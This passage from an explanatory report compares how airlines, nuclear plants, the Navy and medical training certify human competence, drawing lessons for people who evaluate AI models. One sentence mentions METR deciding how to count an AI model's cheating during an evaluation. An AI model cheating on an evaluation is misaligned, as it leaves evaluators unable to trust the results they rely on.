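Part 65 does contain one rule about competence at individual tasks. A mechanic who hasn't done a kind of work before may not approve it without first showing the FAA that they can do it, or doing it under the direct supervision of someone experienced in it. Mechanics must also stay current, usually by having worked as a mechanic, or supervised others, for at least six of the past 24 months. Unlike airline pilots, who are tested every year, they don't have to be retested by an outside assessor.

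One reason for the difference may be that a second person can inspect a repaired brake before the aircraft leaves, but nobody can inspect a landing before it happens. If a job could endanger the aircraft when done badly, the airline must have someone other than the mechanic who did it inspect the work. A model evaluation is more like a repair, since another evaluator can go through the logs before anyone relies on the result. The lead auditor's signature under the Illinois Act is also like a mechanic's.

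### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its speed began to fall. The pilots didn't notice. A device called a stick shaker then warned them that the wings were about to lose lift, and the captain reacted incorrectly. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

Congress responded the next year by unanimously passing a law that raised the standard for first officers. They had needed only a commercial certificate with an instrument rating, which some pilots could get with as few as 190 flight hours, according to The Air Current. From August 2013 they needed an ATP certificate, which in most cases required 1,500 hours. The aim was to reduce accidents caused by inexperience, as Baldwin (2012) explains in *More Experience Required*.

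Both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have kept either of them out of the cockpit. Critics such as the American Action Forum, in *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety*, add that the captains in all three crashes they examine held ATP certificates. They also cite the FAA administrator's testimony that raising the total without considering the quality of the hours was the wrong approach.

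The FAA also couldn't point to accidents that the hours requirement would have prevented, though this doesn't prove that the hours are useless. It estimated that requiring ATP certificates for first officers would cost about $6.4 billion, and it listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". It expected the safety gains, worth about $577 million, to come from the new training course and the type rating, which would cost about $313 million.

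The law let the FAA accept some academic training in place of flight hours, and the FAA used that power to create a restricted ATP certificate. Military pilots can get one with 750 hours, graduates of an approved bachelor's degree in aviation with 1,000, and graduates of a shorter approved course with 1,250. Everyone else needs the full 1,500 hours, which they often build up by teaching beginners in small aeroplanes. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) estimates that qualifying for an airline job costs $80,000 to $100,000 or more.

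### What the Pilot Source Studies found

Researchers at several American universities have tried to find out whether the hours make a difference. Their Pilot Source Studies compare the backgrounds of newly hired pilots at regional airlines, which fly shorter routes and are where many airline careers begin, with how those pilots performed in training.

| Study | Pilots | Airlines | When hired | Total hours of the pilots who did best in initial training |
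|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,156 | 6 | 2005–2009 | 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 | 7 | 2005–2011 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 2013–2015 | 1,500 or fewer |
| 2018 | 9,776 | 5 | 2015–2018 | 1,500 or fewer |

The researchers used the airlines' files to count how many pilots failed to finish training and how many needed extra sessions. In the 2015 study, 104 pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer failed to finish, compared with the roughly 231 expected if hours had made no difference. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found much the same pattern: 95.7% of pilots with 750 to 999 hours completed their training, as did 94.0% of those with 1,000 to 1,500, compared with 89% of all the pilots.

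The pilots with fewer hours probably did better because the groups differed in other ways, not because flying makes people worse pilots. Since 2013, regional airlines have been able to hire pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours only from the military or approved college courses. The low-hours group had therefore already been screened, and most of its members were young and recently out of the classroom. The pilots with thousands of hours who were still applying to regional airlines included people returning to flying after a long break or changing career. Many of the strongest experienced pilots had probably already gone to the major airlines.

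The 2018 results fit this explanation. When the researchers analyzed several characteristics together, age and time since graduation predicted completion more strongly than hours did. About 95% of pilots who had graduated within the past five years finished, compared with 56% of those who had graduated 31 to 35 years earlier. The first two studies, from before the law, don't have the same filter, and their results conflict. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours did best in the 2010 study, but pilots in that range needed more extra training than others in the 2012 study.

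In the 2015 study by Smith and colleagues, pilots with more than 4,500 hours were more likely than expected to drop out of initial training, but those who completed it needed less extra training later. The kind of experience mattered too. Among pilots who had worked mainly for another airline, 81 needed extra time under a check pilot, compared with an expected 150. Among former flight instructors, 279 did, compared with an expected 211. An hour flying an airliner seems to teach more about flying an airliner than an hour instructing a student in a Cessna, but a rule that counts total hours treats them alike. The requirement that captains have 1,000 hours of airline or similar flying makes more sense.

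All of these effects are fairly small, and the data have weaknesses. Pilots reported their own hours, sometimes as estimates and sometimes long before the airline hired them. Airlines kept different records, and in 2018 all five recorded only whether a pilot had passed a test or needed more training, not a score. The sponsors also had a stake in the results. They included the Regional Airline Association, two of the airlines that supplied the data, and a committee of the body that accredits college flying courses, whose graduates did well in the study. The Regional Airline Association now uses the results in *Mind the Gap* to argue that pilots perform better when their training is more recent.

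The largest limitation is that finishing an airline's course doesn't show that a pilot will fly safely for years afterwards. Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017), in another part of *Pilot Source Study 2015*, do not predict how their pilots would perform in regular airline service. A pilot who learns quickly at 24 might still freeze in the kind of thunderstorm an older colleague has encountered many times.

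This is roughly the position of the rule's defenders, who include the families of the Colgan victims and the two pilots' unions, the Air Line Pilots Association and the Allied Pilots Association. They point out that very few passengers died in American airline accidents between the Colgan crash and January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington. Critics complain that the rule has left regional airlines short of pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association replies that those airlines didn't pay enough. Pay has since risen, which benefits the unions' members, so the unions aren't disinterested either.

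The safety record is weaker evidence than it looks, because much else changed at the same time. In November 2013 the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls, which the Buffalo crew had failed to do, and to give remedial training to those who needed it. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from that rule and how much from the flight-hour requirement. Fatal accidents were also rare before 2013, so even a large effect would take many years to detect.

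Total hours look like a poor measure of competence, though not a worthless one. Congress probably chose them because they are easy to count and hard to dispute. The "three years of work" in Europe's code for model evaluators has the same advantages, but it too looks like a poor measure of competence.

### Training to competence instead of hours

Airlines have been moving away from counting hours. Under the FAA's voluntary Advanced Qualification Program, an airline analyses the job, sets a standard for each part of it and trains pilots until they meet it. According to FAA guidance that Smith and colleagues quote, the programme "replaces programmed hours with proficiency-based training and evaluation". It uses realistic scenarios and judges pilots both individually and as members of a crew, so a captain who flies well but ignores a first officer's warning can do badly.

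The programme also produces data on which tasks pilots find difficult, so that the airline can adjust its training. The airline removes pilots' names before sending the data to the FAA, which uses them to judge the programme rather than individual pilots. Airlines were slow to adopt the programme at first. Smith and colleagues found that in 2015 most regional airlines still trained new pilots the traditional way, though some used the programme for recurrent training.

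Evidence-based training takes the idea further by using a large collection of accident reports, flight-recorder data and training results to decide what pilots need to practise now. Its supporters had noticed that pilots were practising the same few emergencies every six months, many of them dating from the early jets, while modern aircraft were crashing for other reasons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, published a manual on evidence-based training in 2013, and European rules now let airlines use it in place of their traditional recurrent checks.

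A session begins with a scenario that the crew hasn't rehearsed, and the instructor watches how they cope. The crew then practise manoeuvres that depend on handling skill, and spend the rest of the session on scenarios aimed at whatever they found hard. The instructor grades a short list of competencies, such as communication, decision-making, managing workload and flying by hand, a skill that pilots can lose when the autopilot does most of the flying. Each competency comes with examples of observable behaviour, much like the risk items in the FAA's test standards.

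The reasoning is that no airline can rehearse every possible failure, but a crew that communicates well and thinks clearly should manage one it has never seen. This is plausible, and it suits any job where the problems keep changing. Like the 1,500-hour rule, though, it is hard to prove because there are too few accidents to compare. The approach is also harder for instructors, who have to grade decision-making instead of checking an altitude.

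ICAO applied the same thinking to beginners in 2006, when it introduced the multi-crew pilot licence. Trainees prepare directly for the first officer's seat of an airliner and need 240 hours, many of which they can spend in a simulator. The United States doesn't issue this licence. An American airline can replace hours with demonstrated proficiency in much of its own training, but it can't hire a civilian first officer with 240 hours, however well that person flies.

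## How does nuclear operation decide who may run a reactor?

An American reactor operator needs a federal licence but can't apply for one without an employer. A power plant has to train the applicant, certify that they are ready and show that it needs another operator. Examiners from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that regulates civilian nuclear power, then test the applicant in person. Both the training and the tests are based on a detailed list of what operators at that plant do.

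### From a job to a standard

The NRC calls this method the systems approach to training. eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), the federal rules for reactor operators, defines it by five elements:

1. a systematic analysis of the job;
2. learning objectives, drawn from that analysis, that describe what trainees should be able to do;
3. training built around those objectives;
4. tests during training of whether trainees have mastered them;
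5. revision of the training in light of how people perform once they are doing the job.

In 1984, NRC staff proposed adopting this approach, which the Defense Department already used, instead of prescribing how much education and experience plant workers must have. The final rule followed in 1993. It covers the people who maintain a plant as well as those who operate it, according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*. Congress later did prescribe experience for airline pilots, requiring a set number of flight hours.

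One control-room task shows how the method works. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, hot water from the reactor flows through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbine. A controller keeps the water in each steam generator at the right level by adjusting the flow into it. If a sensor fails and reads too high, the controller cuts the flow and the real level drops. Unless the operator steps in, the plant's protection system will shut the reactor down, or "trip" it.

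The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a 2026 draft guide for the agency's own reviewers, describes a process that begins with experienced operators, supervisors and training staff listing every task in the job. Each task should have one verb, one object, a beginning and an end, and an observable result. The guide's example, "Respond to steam generator level controller failures," meets this test. "Understand the steam generators" would not, because nobody could see when the operator had finished.

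The plant then decides which tasks need formal training, usually by rating how difficult, important and frequent each one is. Reading a thermometer probably needs no formal training, but responding to the controller failure probably needs both initial training and regular refreshers, because a mistake could shut down the plant and operators seldom get to practise it on shift.

The task analysis comes next and sets out the starting conditions, the steps, the necessary knowledge and skills, and the standard. In this case, the plant is running at full power when the controller receives a false signal. The operator must know which instruments feed the controller and how it reacts to a bad reading, and must be able to control the water by hand. The analysis also covers what to do if the equipment doesn't respond as expected. To meet the standard, the operator must return the water level to its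 normal range before the reactor trips.

Trainers teach the parts in that order because a trainee who doesn't know what feeds the controller can't work out why it is responding wrongly. For the test, they simulate a reactor at full power and make the controller's input fail. The trainee passes by stabilising the water level before a trip.

Two assessors watching the same attempt should nearly always agree on the result. But a trainee might still pass by luck, for example by taking manual control before working out what had gone wrong. Separate questions about the instruments and the controller help assessors detect this.

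The test must also require the trainee to do what the objective describes. If the objective is to control the flow of water by hand, the NRC wouldn't accept a test in which the trainee only sets up the equipment or watches it. A test can instead demand more than the objective does. If the objective is to describe a pump's interlocks, the automatic conditions that start or block it, a trainee could meet that objective and still fail a question that requires predicting the pump's state half an hour into an accident.

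The fifth element is the hardest to carry out. Some months after training, the plant should check how well people do their jobs, for instance by observing them and interviewing their supervisors. It also has to decide whether a mistake came from poor training or another cause, such as faulty equipment or a bad procedure. These checks work well for everyday tasks, but, as in aviation, serious accidents are too rare to show whose training was best.

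### Training on the job, and a separate test

Trainees can't learn everything in a control room simulator, because much of the work takes place among the pumps, valves and electrical cabinets elsewhere in the plant. They learn that work through on-the-job training, in which a qualified worker explains a task, demonstrates it and then supervises while the trainee does it. In the task performance evaluation that follows, the trainee works without coaching, and an evaluator compares what they do with a written standard.

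The task might be to start a main feedwater pump when the shift supervisor orders it, following the plant's procedure. The evaluator's guide should specify the starting conditions, the equipment and the cues the evaluator can give, so that one trainee doesn't get more help than another. Each trainee has to pass individually, even if a team normally does the work. If the plant can't make the pump available, the trainee may have to walk through the procedure, pointing to each control and explaining what they would do.

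Under the NRC's draft guide, an instructor or an experienced worker can run the evaluation if they have qualified as an evaluator. There are good reasons to choose someone other than the trainer. Trainers get used to helping, so they may glance at the right valve or ask a question that gives away the next step. They may also give credit for what they know the trainee meant to do. A failure reflects badly on their teaching. If the trainer has a bad habit, the trainee has probably copied it, and only someone else is likely to notice.

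If the trainer and the evaluator must be different people, the plant needs a second qualified person for each task, and the evaluation loses some of what the trainer knows about the trainee. A sensible compromise is for the trainer to decide when the trainee is ready and the evaluator to decide whether the trainee passes. Flight instructors and examiners divide the work in a similar way.

### Getting a licence

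Anyone who operates controls that directly affect a reactor's power or its chain reaction needs an operator's licence. A senior operator's licence also lets the holder direct other operators. Trainees can use the controls without a licence only while a licensed operator is present and directing them.

A representative of the plant must certify that the applicant has completed the plant's training and must request the exam in writing. The applicant must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity (roughly, how quickly the chain reaction is growing or dying away), on either the real plant or a simulator that closely copies it. The plant also certifies the applicant's health, based on a physician's examination.

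The written exam draws its questions from 14 subjects, from reactor physics to the plant's emergency procedures. The exam for senior operators adds seven more, including how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. The usual pass mark is 80%.

The plant may write, supervise and mark this exam, even though an employer who needs operators has a reason to make it easy. The NRC limits this problem by approving every exam in advance, and it can insist on writing and marking the exam itself. Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for generous marking.

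Plausible wrong answers make multiple-choice questions harder to guess. The NRC's draft guide suggests using answers that would have been right under a recently replaced procedure, or that a candidate would reach by reading the wrong curve on a graph. When a candidate chooses one, trainers can recognise the mistake and know what to teach again.

The plant may also draft the operating test, but NRC examiners give it. The test consists of a walk-through and a simulator test. During the walk-through, the examiner gives the applicant one task at a time, some in the control room and some out in the plant. A few tasks include a complication. For example, a valve that should open when the applicant starts a pump might stay shut, so the examiner can see whether the applicant notices and opens it by hand.

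In the simulator, the applicant works in a crew, with other people filling any empty seats, and faults occur one after another. The applicant has to operate the plant, follow its procedures and work well with the crew. This is closer to the real job than a series of separate tasks, but it is more difficult to mark because a crewmate's mistake can make the applicant's work easier or harder.

Examiners agree beforehand on the critical tasks and on what would count as failing them, so that marking is consistent. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021) gives an example of a bad standard, which requires the applicant to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An applicant could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet this standard, so it needs a lower limit as well. The NRC therefore advises examiners to ask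 how somebody could fail a task, as well as how they could complete it.

If an applicant's error causes an automatic shutdown that the expected response would have avoided, the applicant has shown a "significant" deficiency. In the steam generator example, the operator has failed to respond as expected even if the safety system protected the reactor.

NRC reviewers also grade the exam that the plant writes. They mark each proposed task or event as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, then calculate the percentage that are unsatisfactory. In one worked example, 7 of 48 items were unsatisfactory, or 14.6%. Few employers who write their own sign-off tests get this kind of outside review.

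Someone who fails can apply again after two months. After a second failure the wait is six months, and after each later one it is two years. The applicant must report their extra training each time, and for the first retry the plant must certify that they are ready. The NRC may excuse them from a part they have passed.

### Keeping it

A licence covers only the facility and controls it specifies. It lasts six years, but ends sooner if the holder leaves the plant or the plant no longer needs them to hold it. An operator who moves to another plant has to apply again. The NRC can waive the tests for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but only if they have learned the new plant's procedures.

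These were the requirements for power reactors in July 2026:

| Requirement | How often | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a licensed position | Every calendar quarter | The plant |
| Operating test | Every year | The plant, unless the NRC gives the test itself |
| Requalification programme, with a comprehensive written exam | A new cycle at least every 24 months | The plant, unless the NRC gives the exam itself |
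| Medical examination | Every two years | A physician |
| Renewal of the licence | Every six years | The NRC, largely on the plant's evidence |

Some of this may change because the NRC is rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* scheduled a proposed rule affecting Part 55 for June 2026.

The shift requirement is much stricter than the three take-offs and landings that keep a pilot current. An operator must spend at least 56 hours every quarter doing the job, so a manager with a licence can't stay current by visiting the control room now and then. But a quiet shift counts as much as a difficult one, and an operator could easily go years without seeing a serious fault.

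Requalification training fills some of that gap. Under the standard programme, operators must practise starting up and shutting down the reactor every year, along with emergencies such as losing coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they must practise other failures, such as a control rod that won't move. They can use a simulator for anything that doesn't come up at the real plant. The eCFR rules also let the NRC approve a different programme if the plant developed it using the systems approach.

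An operator who misses the minimum shifts must work at least 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position they will be taking up, before they can return. The hours must include a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts. A plant representative then certifies that the operator's qualifications are current. This is a good way to restore currency because it gives the operator time to learn what has changed and lets someone else see whether their skills have declined.

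After the first licence, the NRC relies heavily on people at the plant to vouch for its operators. It could retest every operator itself, but it usually accepts the plant's certificate that they have passed. At renewal, it can also accept the employer's statement that the operator has worked competently and safely, though it checks the operator's record for violations.

### A signature for every item

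The US Navy uses sign-off more extensively than civilian plants do. Sailors who will run its reactors first study at a nuclear power school and train on a working reactor. When they join a ship or submarine, they must qualify again for each position they will fill.

A new sailor receives a qualification card listing the many things they must know and do for the position, or "watch station", they are training for. One line might require the sailor to draw a cooling system from memory, and another to explain what causes a particular alarm or to start a piece of equipment. For each line, the sailor has to persuade someone authorized to sign it that they have mastered the material. They also stand watches supervised by a qualified sailor.

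Once the card is full, the sailor typically takes a written exam and then faces an oral board of experienced people, who can ask about anything on the card. The best questions tend to connect several lines, such as what happens to the steam plant if a certain electrical supply fails. Someone who learned each system separately, just well enough to get the signature, will soon struggle to answer. The commanding officer, or someone acting for them, makes the final decision.

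This is the fullest form of item-by-item sign-off. The card shows exactly what the sailor still has to learn. Because many people sign it, one lenient supervisor can't qualify a sailor alone, and each signer can be identified. On a submarine, the signers also have an unusually good reason to be careful, because they live close to the reactor.

But sailors quickly learn who signs easily. A crew short of qualified people also has a reason to rush qualification, because each newly qualified sailor means fewer watches for everyone else. Sailors have sometimes cheated on nuclear qualification. And a card with a hundred quick signatures can look thorough but may be worth less than one with ten careful signatures.

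The oral board partly checks the card, but boards can also be inconsistent. One may spend an hour on electrical faults and another on chemistry. For civilian plants that use oral boards, the NRC recommends a defined range of questions, guidance on choosing among them, a clear grading scale and, when possible, more than one grader. This makes the results fairer but leaves the board less free to keep questioning a candidate whose answer sounds rehearsed.

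The Navy periodically sends outside examiners aboard to check the ship's own judgment of its sailors. The examiners question the crew and watch them respond to simulated faults. If sailors with fully signed qualification cards can't answer basic questions, the people who signed the cards probably approved them too easily.

### Checking the people who sign

Civilian plants also have an outside check, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The companies that ran American reactors set it up after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 to raise standards across the industry. Its accrediting board held its first formal meeting in Atlanta in August 1983 and accredited five training programmes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

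For the large reactors now in service, the NRC accepts this accreditation as a way to meet its training requirements. It can still inspect the training, and does so when an event at a plant suggests that the training was at fault.

The NRC's "vertical slice" review is an inspection method that would suit almost any system of sign-offs. The inspector picks one task and follows it through the whole training programme. For the steam generator failure, the inspector would read the task analysis, compare it with the learning objectives and the lesson, check that the test matches, and look at the records to see whether operators were trained as often as they should have been. The inspector can also start from a lesson and work backwards. Either way, the inspector learns a good deal about how reliable the signatures are without retesting anyone.

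The inspector scores each part of the programme 1 or 0, and complete paperwork isn't enough for a 1. If a plant has properly documented its job analysis but wrongly marked an essential task as needing no training, the score is 0, because operators won't learn something they need.

INPO is an industry body funded by the companies whose programmes it accredits, so its independence is open to question. But those companies share a strong interest in strict standards, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The NRC's own tests provide a further check, since both organisations would have to ask why if applicants from an accredited programme kept failing. Most mechanics and technicians take no such federal exam, so accreditation matters more for them.

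INPO hasn't yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors, whose designs differ from those of today's large plants. The NRC would have to review such a programme before relying on it. Until then, NRC staff will have to assess the training for those reactors themselves. Accreditors also need to know the work, and a new technology can arrive before any accreditor is ready to assess training for it.

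### What the system depends on

It is worth spending years analysing the job and building lessons around it because a plant changes little and its control room may be in use for decades. When engineers modify the plant, trainers can compare the change with the existing task list. But the NRC advises against borrowing a list from an earlier reactor design. Model evaluators face a new product every few months, and much of what they learned about the last one may not apply.

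Nuclear operators also have written procedures for most of what they do, including emergencies, so an assessor can compare an operator's actions with an agreed right answer. The NRC's exam standards include guidelines for freezing a plant's procedures before an exam, presumably so that the right answers don't change while people are preparing for it. Model evaluators often lack an agreed answer, as METR did when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

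Procedures help an assessor less when machines carry them out, because an operator's task in a highly automated reactor may shrink to "monitor the operation of" a system, which leaves very little to watch. The NRC wants plants to analyse the thinking behind such work, including how well operators understand what the automation is doing. Its new rules for advanced reactors, in the eCFR, also distinguish between plants that depend on operators to limit an accident and plants that can do so without them. It makes sense to demand more proof of competence where the operator is part of the safety system.

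The simulator also has to behave like the plant, or applicants could learn the wrong response and get credit for it in the exam. Plants must therefore keep testing their simulators and correct any differences from the plant that they find. Before an operating test, they must have the results of any uncorrected test failures available for the NRC. If applicants make their required changes to reactor power on a simulator, it must model the plant's most recent fuel load.

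Finally, the same regulator, the NRC, has authority over both the operator and the plant. It licenses the reactor, approves the exam and can suspend an operator's licence, so a plant that certifies people carelessly could put its own licence at risk. AI companies in the United States have no comparable regulator overseeing whom they appoint as evaluators.

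## How far can a supervisor's sign-off be trusted?

Airlines and nuclear plants rely on supervisors who watch someone work and then sign off on their competence. The sign-off means little if another supervisor watching the same person would have refused it. Psychologists have measured this disagreement for decades, usually by having two supervisors rate the same workers and correlating their ratings.

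### How well supervisors agree

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined the existing studies and found an average inter-rater reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall job performance, based on 40 samples and 14,650 workers. Supervisors agreed with each other more than peer raters did. They were also more consistent with themselves than with one another, so much of the disagreement probably comes from lasting differences in how they see the job rather than from carelessness.

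A correlation of 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings means that about half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings reflects something the other would also see. The rest is specific to the rater or noise. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a worker whom one supervisor puts in the top half has about a two-in-three chance of being put there by another, compared with one in two by chance.

Some psychologists thought the 0.52 estimate was too low. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defended it in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52* by pointing to other estimates, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.60. Among these, Conway and Huffcutt's estimate was 0.50, based on 69 samples with 10,369 people.

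*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gives the newest estimate, a higher average reliability of 0.65 across 132 samples. Its method keeps large studies from dominating the result, whereas a single study supplied most of the workers behind the 1996 figure. The paper also advises against using one average for every job, because reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else. Managers may be harder to judge because their results take longer to appear and depend more on other people.

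Reliability also depends on the purpose of the rating. It is about 0.61 when supervisors rate people only for research, but about 0.45 when the ratings affect pay or promotion, and a sign-off has similar consequences. But supervisors in these studies mostly rated somebody's work in general, on a scale. They should agree much more on a specific question, such as whether a trainee kept the water in a steam generator at the right level.

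### Flight examiners disagree too

Ratings of pilOts' performance can vary even though flight examiners have published standards and can all watch the same flight, which should help them judge better than office managers do. In the first part of *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots rated performances on a standard form with six criteria, each scored on a five-point scale. The ratings varied considerably between examiners, captains and first officers. Eighteen pilots then rated performances in pairs while explaining their thinking, and the researchers concluded that there were good reasons for the differences.

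*Should we pursue inter-rater reliability or diversity?* describes a study in which six airline captains, working in pairs, watched two videos and judged how both pilots in the cockpit had performed. Some gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. For example, two assessors might both notice that a pilot took a long time to decide, but one might call it caution and the other hesitation.

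Examiners can miss a need for training or see one that isn't there. Halldale's *EATS Data* describes an analysis of 2,662 instructor ratings, presented at a 2025 training conference. A third of the instructors missed training needs, which is a safety problem, and 28.2% saw a need for training in pilots who were proficient by the airline's own standard, which wastes money.

Airlines try to reduce these differences by training the assessors. Instructors typically grade a recorded flight, compare their grades with each other's and with an agreed reference grade, and discuss why they differed. A workshop for flight instructors at Purdue University, described in *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation*, also taught them what behaviour to look for and how to judge each aspect of performance separately. Airlines in the FAA's Advanced Qualification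 Program must train and periodically recalibrate their instructors in rating crews, according to American Institutes for Research's *Gold Standards Training* (2002).

Assessors can reach high agreement in these sessions. An FAA table in *Reliability of CRM Evaluations* gives an agreement index of 0.85 for regional airline instructors rating crews' technical performance during training. But this index measures how closely the ratings cluster, so it isn't comparable with the 0.52 for supervisors. Instructors who gave every crew a 3 would score perfectly without distinguishing good crews from bad ones.

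It is less clear how much of the improvement lasts once instructors are back at work. *Improving Rater Calibration and Performance in Aviation* (Holt, 2002) describes an airline that used five measures of agreement to train its instructors. After three years of data from two fleets, some aspects of reliability and validity still needed further training. If an organisation trains its assessors only once, their ratings will probably diverge again.

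### Asking several people

A cheaper remedy is to ask more than one supervisor. If their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel when somebody averages the ratings, while whatever the supervisors all see correctly remains. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

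With three raters and a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the reliability of their average rating is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. This is because half of the variation in each rating is signal and half is noise. Averaging three ratings cuts the noise to a third, from 0.5 to about 0.17, so the signal's share of the variation rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.17), or 0.75. Shen and colleagues start from a single-supervisor reliability of 0.52 and get 0.68 with two supervisors and 0.76 with three.

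Adding raters brings quickly diminishing returns. Going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.25, but reaching 0.9 takes nine, and few workplaces have nine people who know a trainee's work well.

The formula also fails if the raters share their errors. Suppose half of each rater's error is common to all three, perhaps because the same person trained them or because they all like the trainee. Any two of them would then correlate at 0.75, and the formula would put the reliability of their average at 0.90, but only 60% of the variation in that average would reflect the trainee's work. If their errors were independent, the formula would correctly give 0.75, so sharing errors raises the estimated reliability while lowering the actual reliability.

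### How much help does the trainee need?

Doctors have tried changing the question that supervisors are asked about trainees. A supervisor who has to rate a trainee as "below average", "average" or "above average" must first decide what an average trainee is like, and supervisors disagree about that. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch professor of medical education, developed the idea of entrustable professional activities, which are pieces of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee. One example is performing a lumbar puncture on a child, which involves taking fluid from around the spinal cord.

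The assessor has to say how much supervision the trainee needs for that activity. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* lists the five levels that medical schools and hospitals use most often:

1. The trainee may watch but not do the work.
2. The trainee may do it with a supervisor present and actively directing.
3. The trainee may do it with a supervisor quickly available on request.
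4. The trainee may do it with a supervisor at a distance, or checking afterwards.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior colleagues.

On some scales, supervisors rate what just happened. A surgeon using one from Ottawa chooses among statements that run from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". *Scales, numbers, and words to support entrustment decisions about trainees* (Burch, de Graaf and colleagues, 2024) describes newer scales on which supervisors judge how much supervision the trainee should have next time. This judgment is closer to what an employer needs to know, but it is harder to make because the supervisor has to predict how the trainee will handle a different patient.

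In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate names four conditions for trusting a trainee: ability, integrity, reliability (being conscientious and predictable) and humility (knowing one's limits and asking for help). A skilled trainee who hides mistakes may need closer supervision than a slower one who reports them. *AAPM WGEPA Report 437* applies the same idea to medical physicists, including whether a trainee can be trusted to present results honestly and admit errors. This is hard to test in an exam, but someone who has worked beside the trainee for months may know.

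ten Cate also separates the decisions that supervisors make every day, about one trainee and one patient, from a formal decision that the trainee may do this kind of work unsupervised from now on. For the formal decision he recommends several sources of evidence, including tests and the views of different colleagues, so one supervisor's good impression shouldn't be enough.

### What the new question changed

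Anaesthetists were well placed to try this because they regularly decide whether they can leave a trainee alone with an unconscious patient. In *Can I leave the theatre?* (2014), Weller, Misur and colleagues analysed 338 assessments, each of a trainee handling one case. Supervisors scored the trainee in the usual way and also recorded how closely they needed to supervise. The researchers then compared each trainee's independence with what they would expect for a case of that difficulty, since even a good trainee needs help with a very sick patient.

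*Entrustability Scales* (Rekman, Gofton and colleagues, 2016) reports that supervisors needed 9 assessments to reach a reliable verdict by this method, compared with 50 when they judged trainees against what they expected at that stage of training. Weller and colleagues compared their results with earlier studies of conventional scoring, which could have involved different kinds of trainees and cases, so some of the gap may have other causes. But a fivefold difference is large, and the new scores also identified trainees who were performing below expectations.

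Australian and New Zealand anaesthetists use a form with concrete rating descriptions, which two supervisors are more likely to interpret the same way than a word like "satisfactory". At the lowest level on ANZCA's *WBA mini CEX paper form*, the supervisor isn't comfortable leaving the trainee alone in the operating theatre for any period of time. At the next level, the supervisor would go for a short coffee break in the theatre tearoom.

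A much larger study of the same training programme supports the first. *Making robust assessments of specialist trainees' workplace performance* (2017), by Weller, Castanelli and colleagues, analysed 7,808 assessments, a year's worth from the whole programme. Nine assessments per trainee gave a reliability above 0.8 after the researchers adjusted for how much supervision a trainee at that stage should need. About 3% of trainees had average scores below the expected standard. The college that runs the programme funded the study.

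Medical schools have had less success. Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues (2024), in *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, analysed 53,565 assessments of students at seven institutions. In most of their analyses, differences between students explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The number of observations needed for a reliability of 0.7 ranged from 3 to more than 560, with a median of 60. Choosing particular assessors or a different scale didn't consistently help. The researchers concluded that the scores could be useful as feedback but weren't consistently reliable enough for high-stakes decisions.

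Yet Lister, Jaffer and colleagues found in *Implementation of Core Entrustable Professional Activities in the Internal Medicine Clerkship* that five assessments by five raters were enough for a reliability of 0.80. They used 10,034 assessments of 398 students, all at the University of Minnesota, so the result may depend on how that school runs its assessments.

The studies are easier to compare if we use the Spearman-Brown formula backwards to estimate the reliability of a single observation. This is about 0.31 where nine observations give 0.8, and about 0.04, close to useless, where it takes 60 to reach 0.7. Both are below the 0.52 for ordinary supervisors, probably because those supervisors had usually known the worker for months and weren't judging one case.

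One likely reason for the difference is that the anaesthetist has to decide whether to leave the room. A supervisor of medical students seldom faces that choice, because students don't treat patients alone, so the question is hypothetical. Changing the words on a form may achieve little if the supervisor never has to act on the answer.

Australia has nevertheless used workplace assessment to certify foreign-trained doctors, as an alternative to a clinical exam. In the programme described in *Composite reliability of workplace-based assessment of international medical graduates*, a doctor first had to pass English and multiple-choice exams. Then, during six months of employment, assessors watched the doctor with patients at least 12 times and held five discussions of the doctor's cases. At least six different people had to take part. This is a lot of work for one certificate, but going by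 the reliability figures, a certificate based on supervisors' judgement would need roughly this much.

### Why supervisors pass people they doubt

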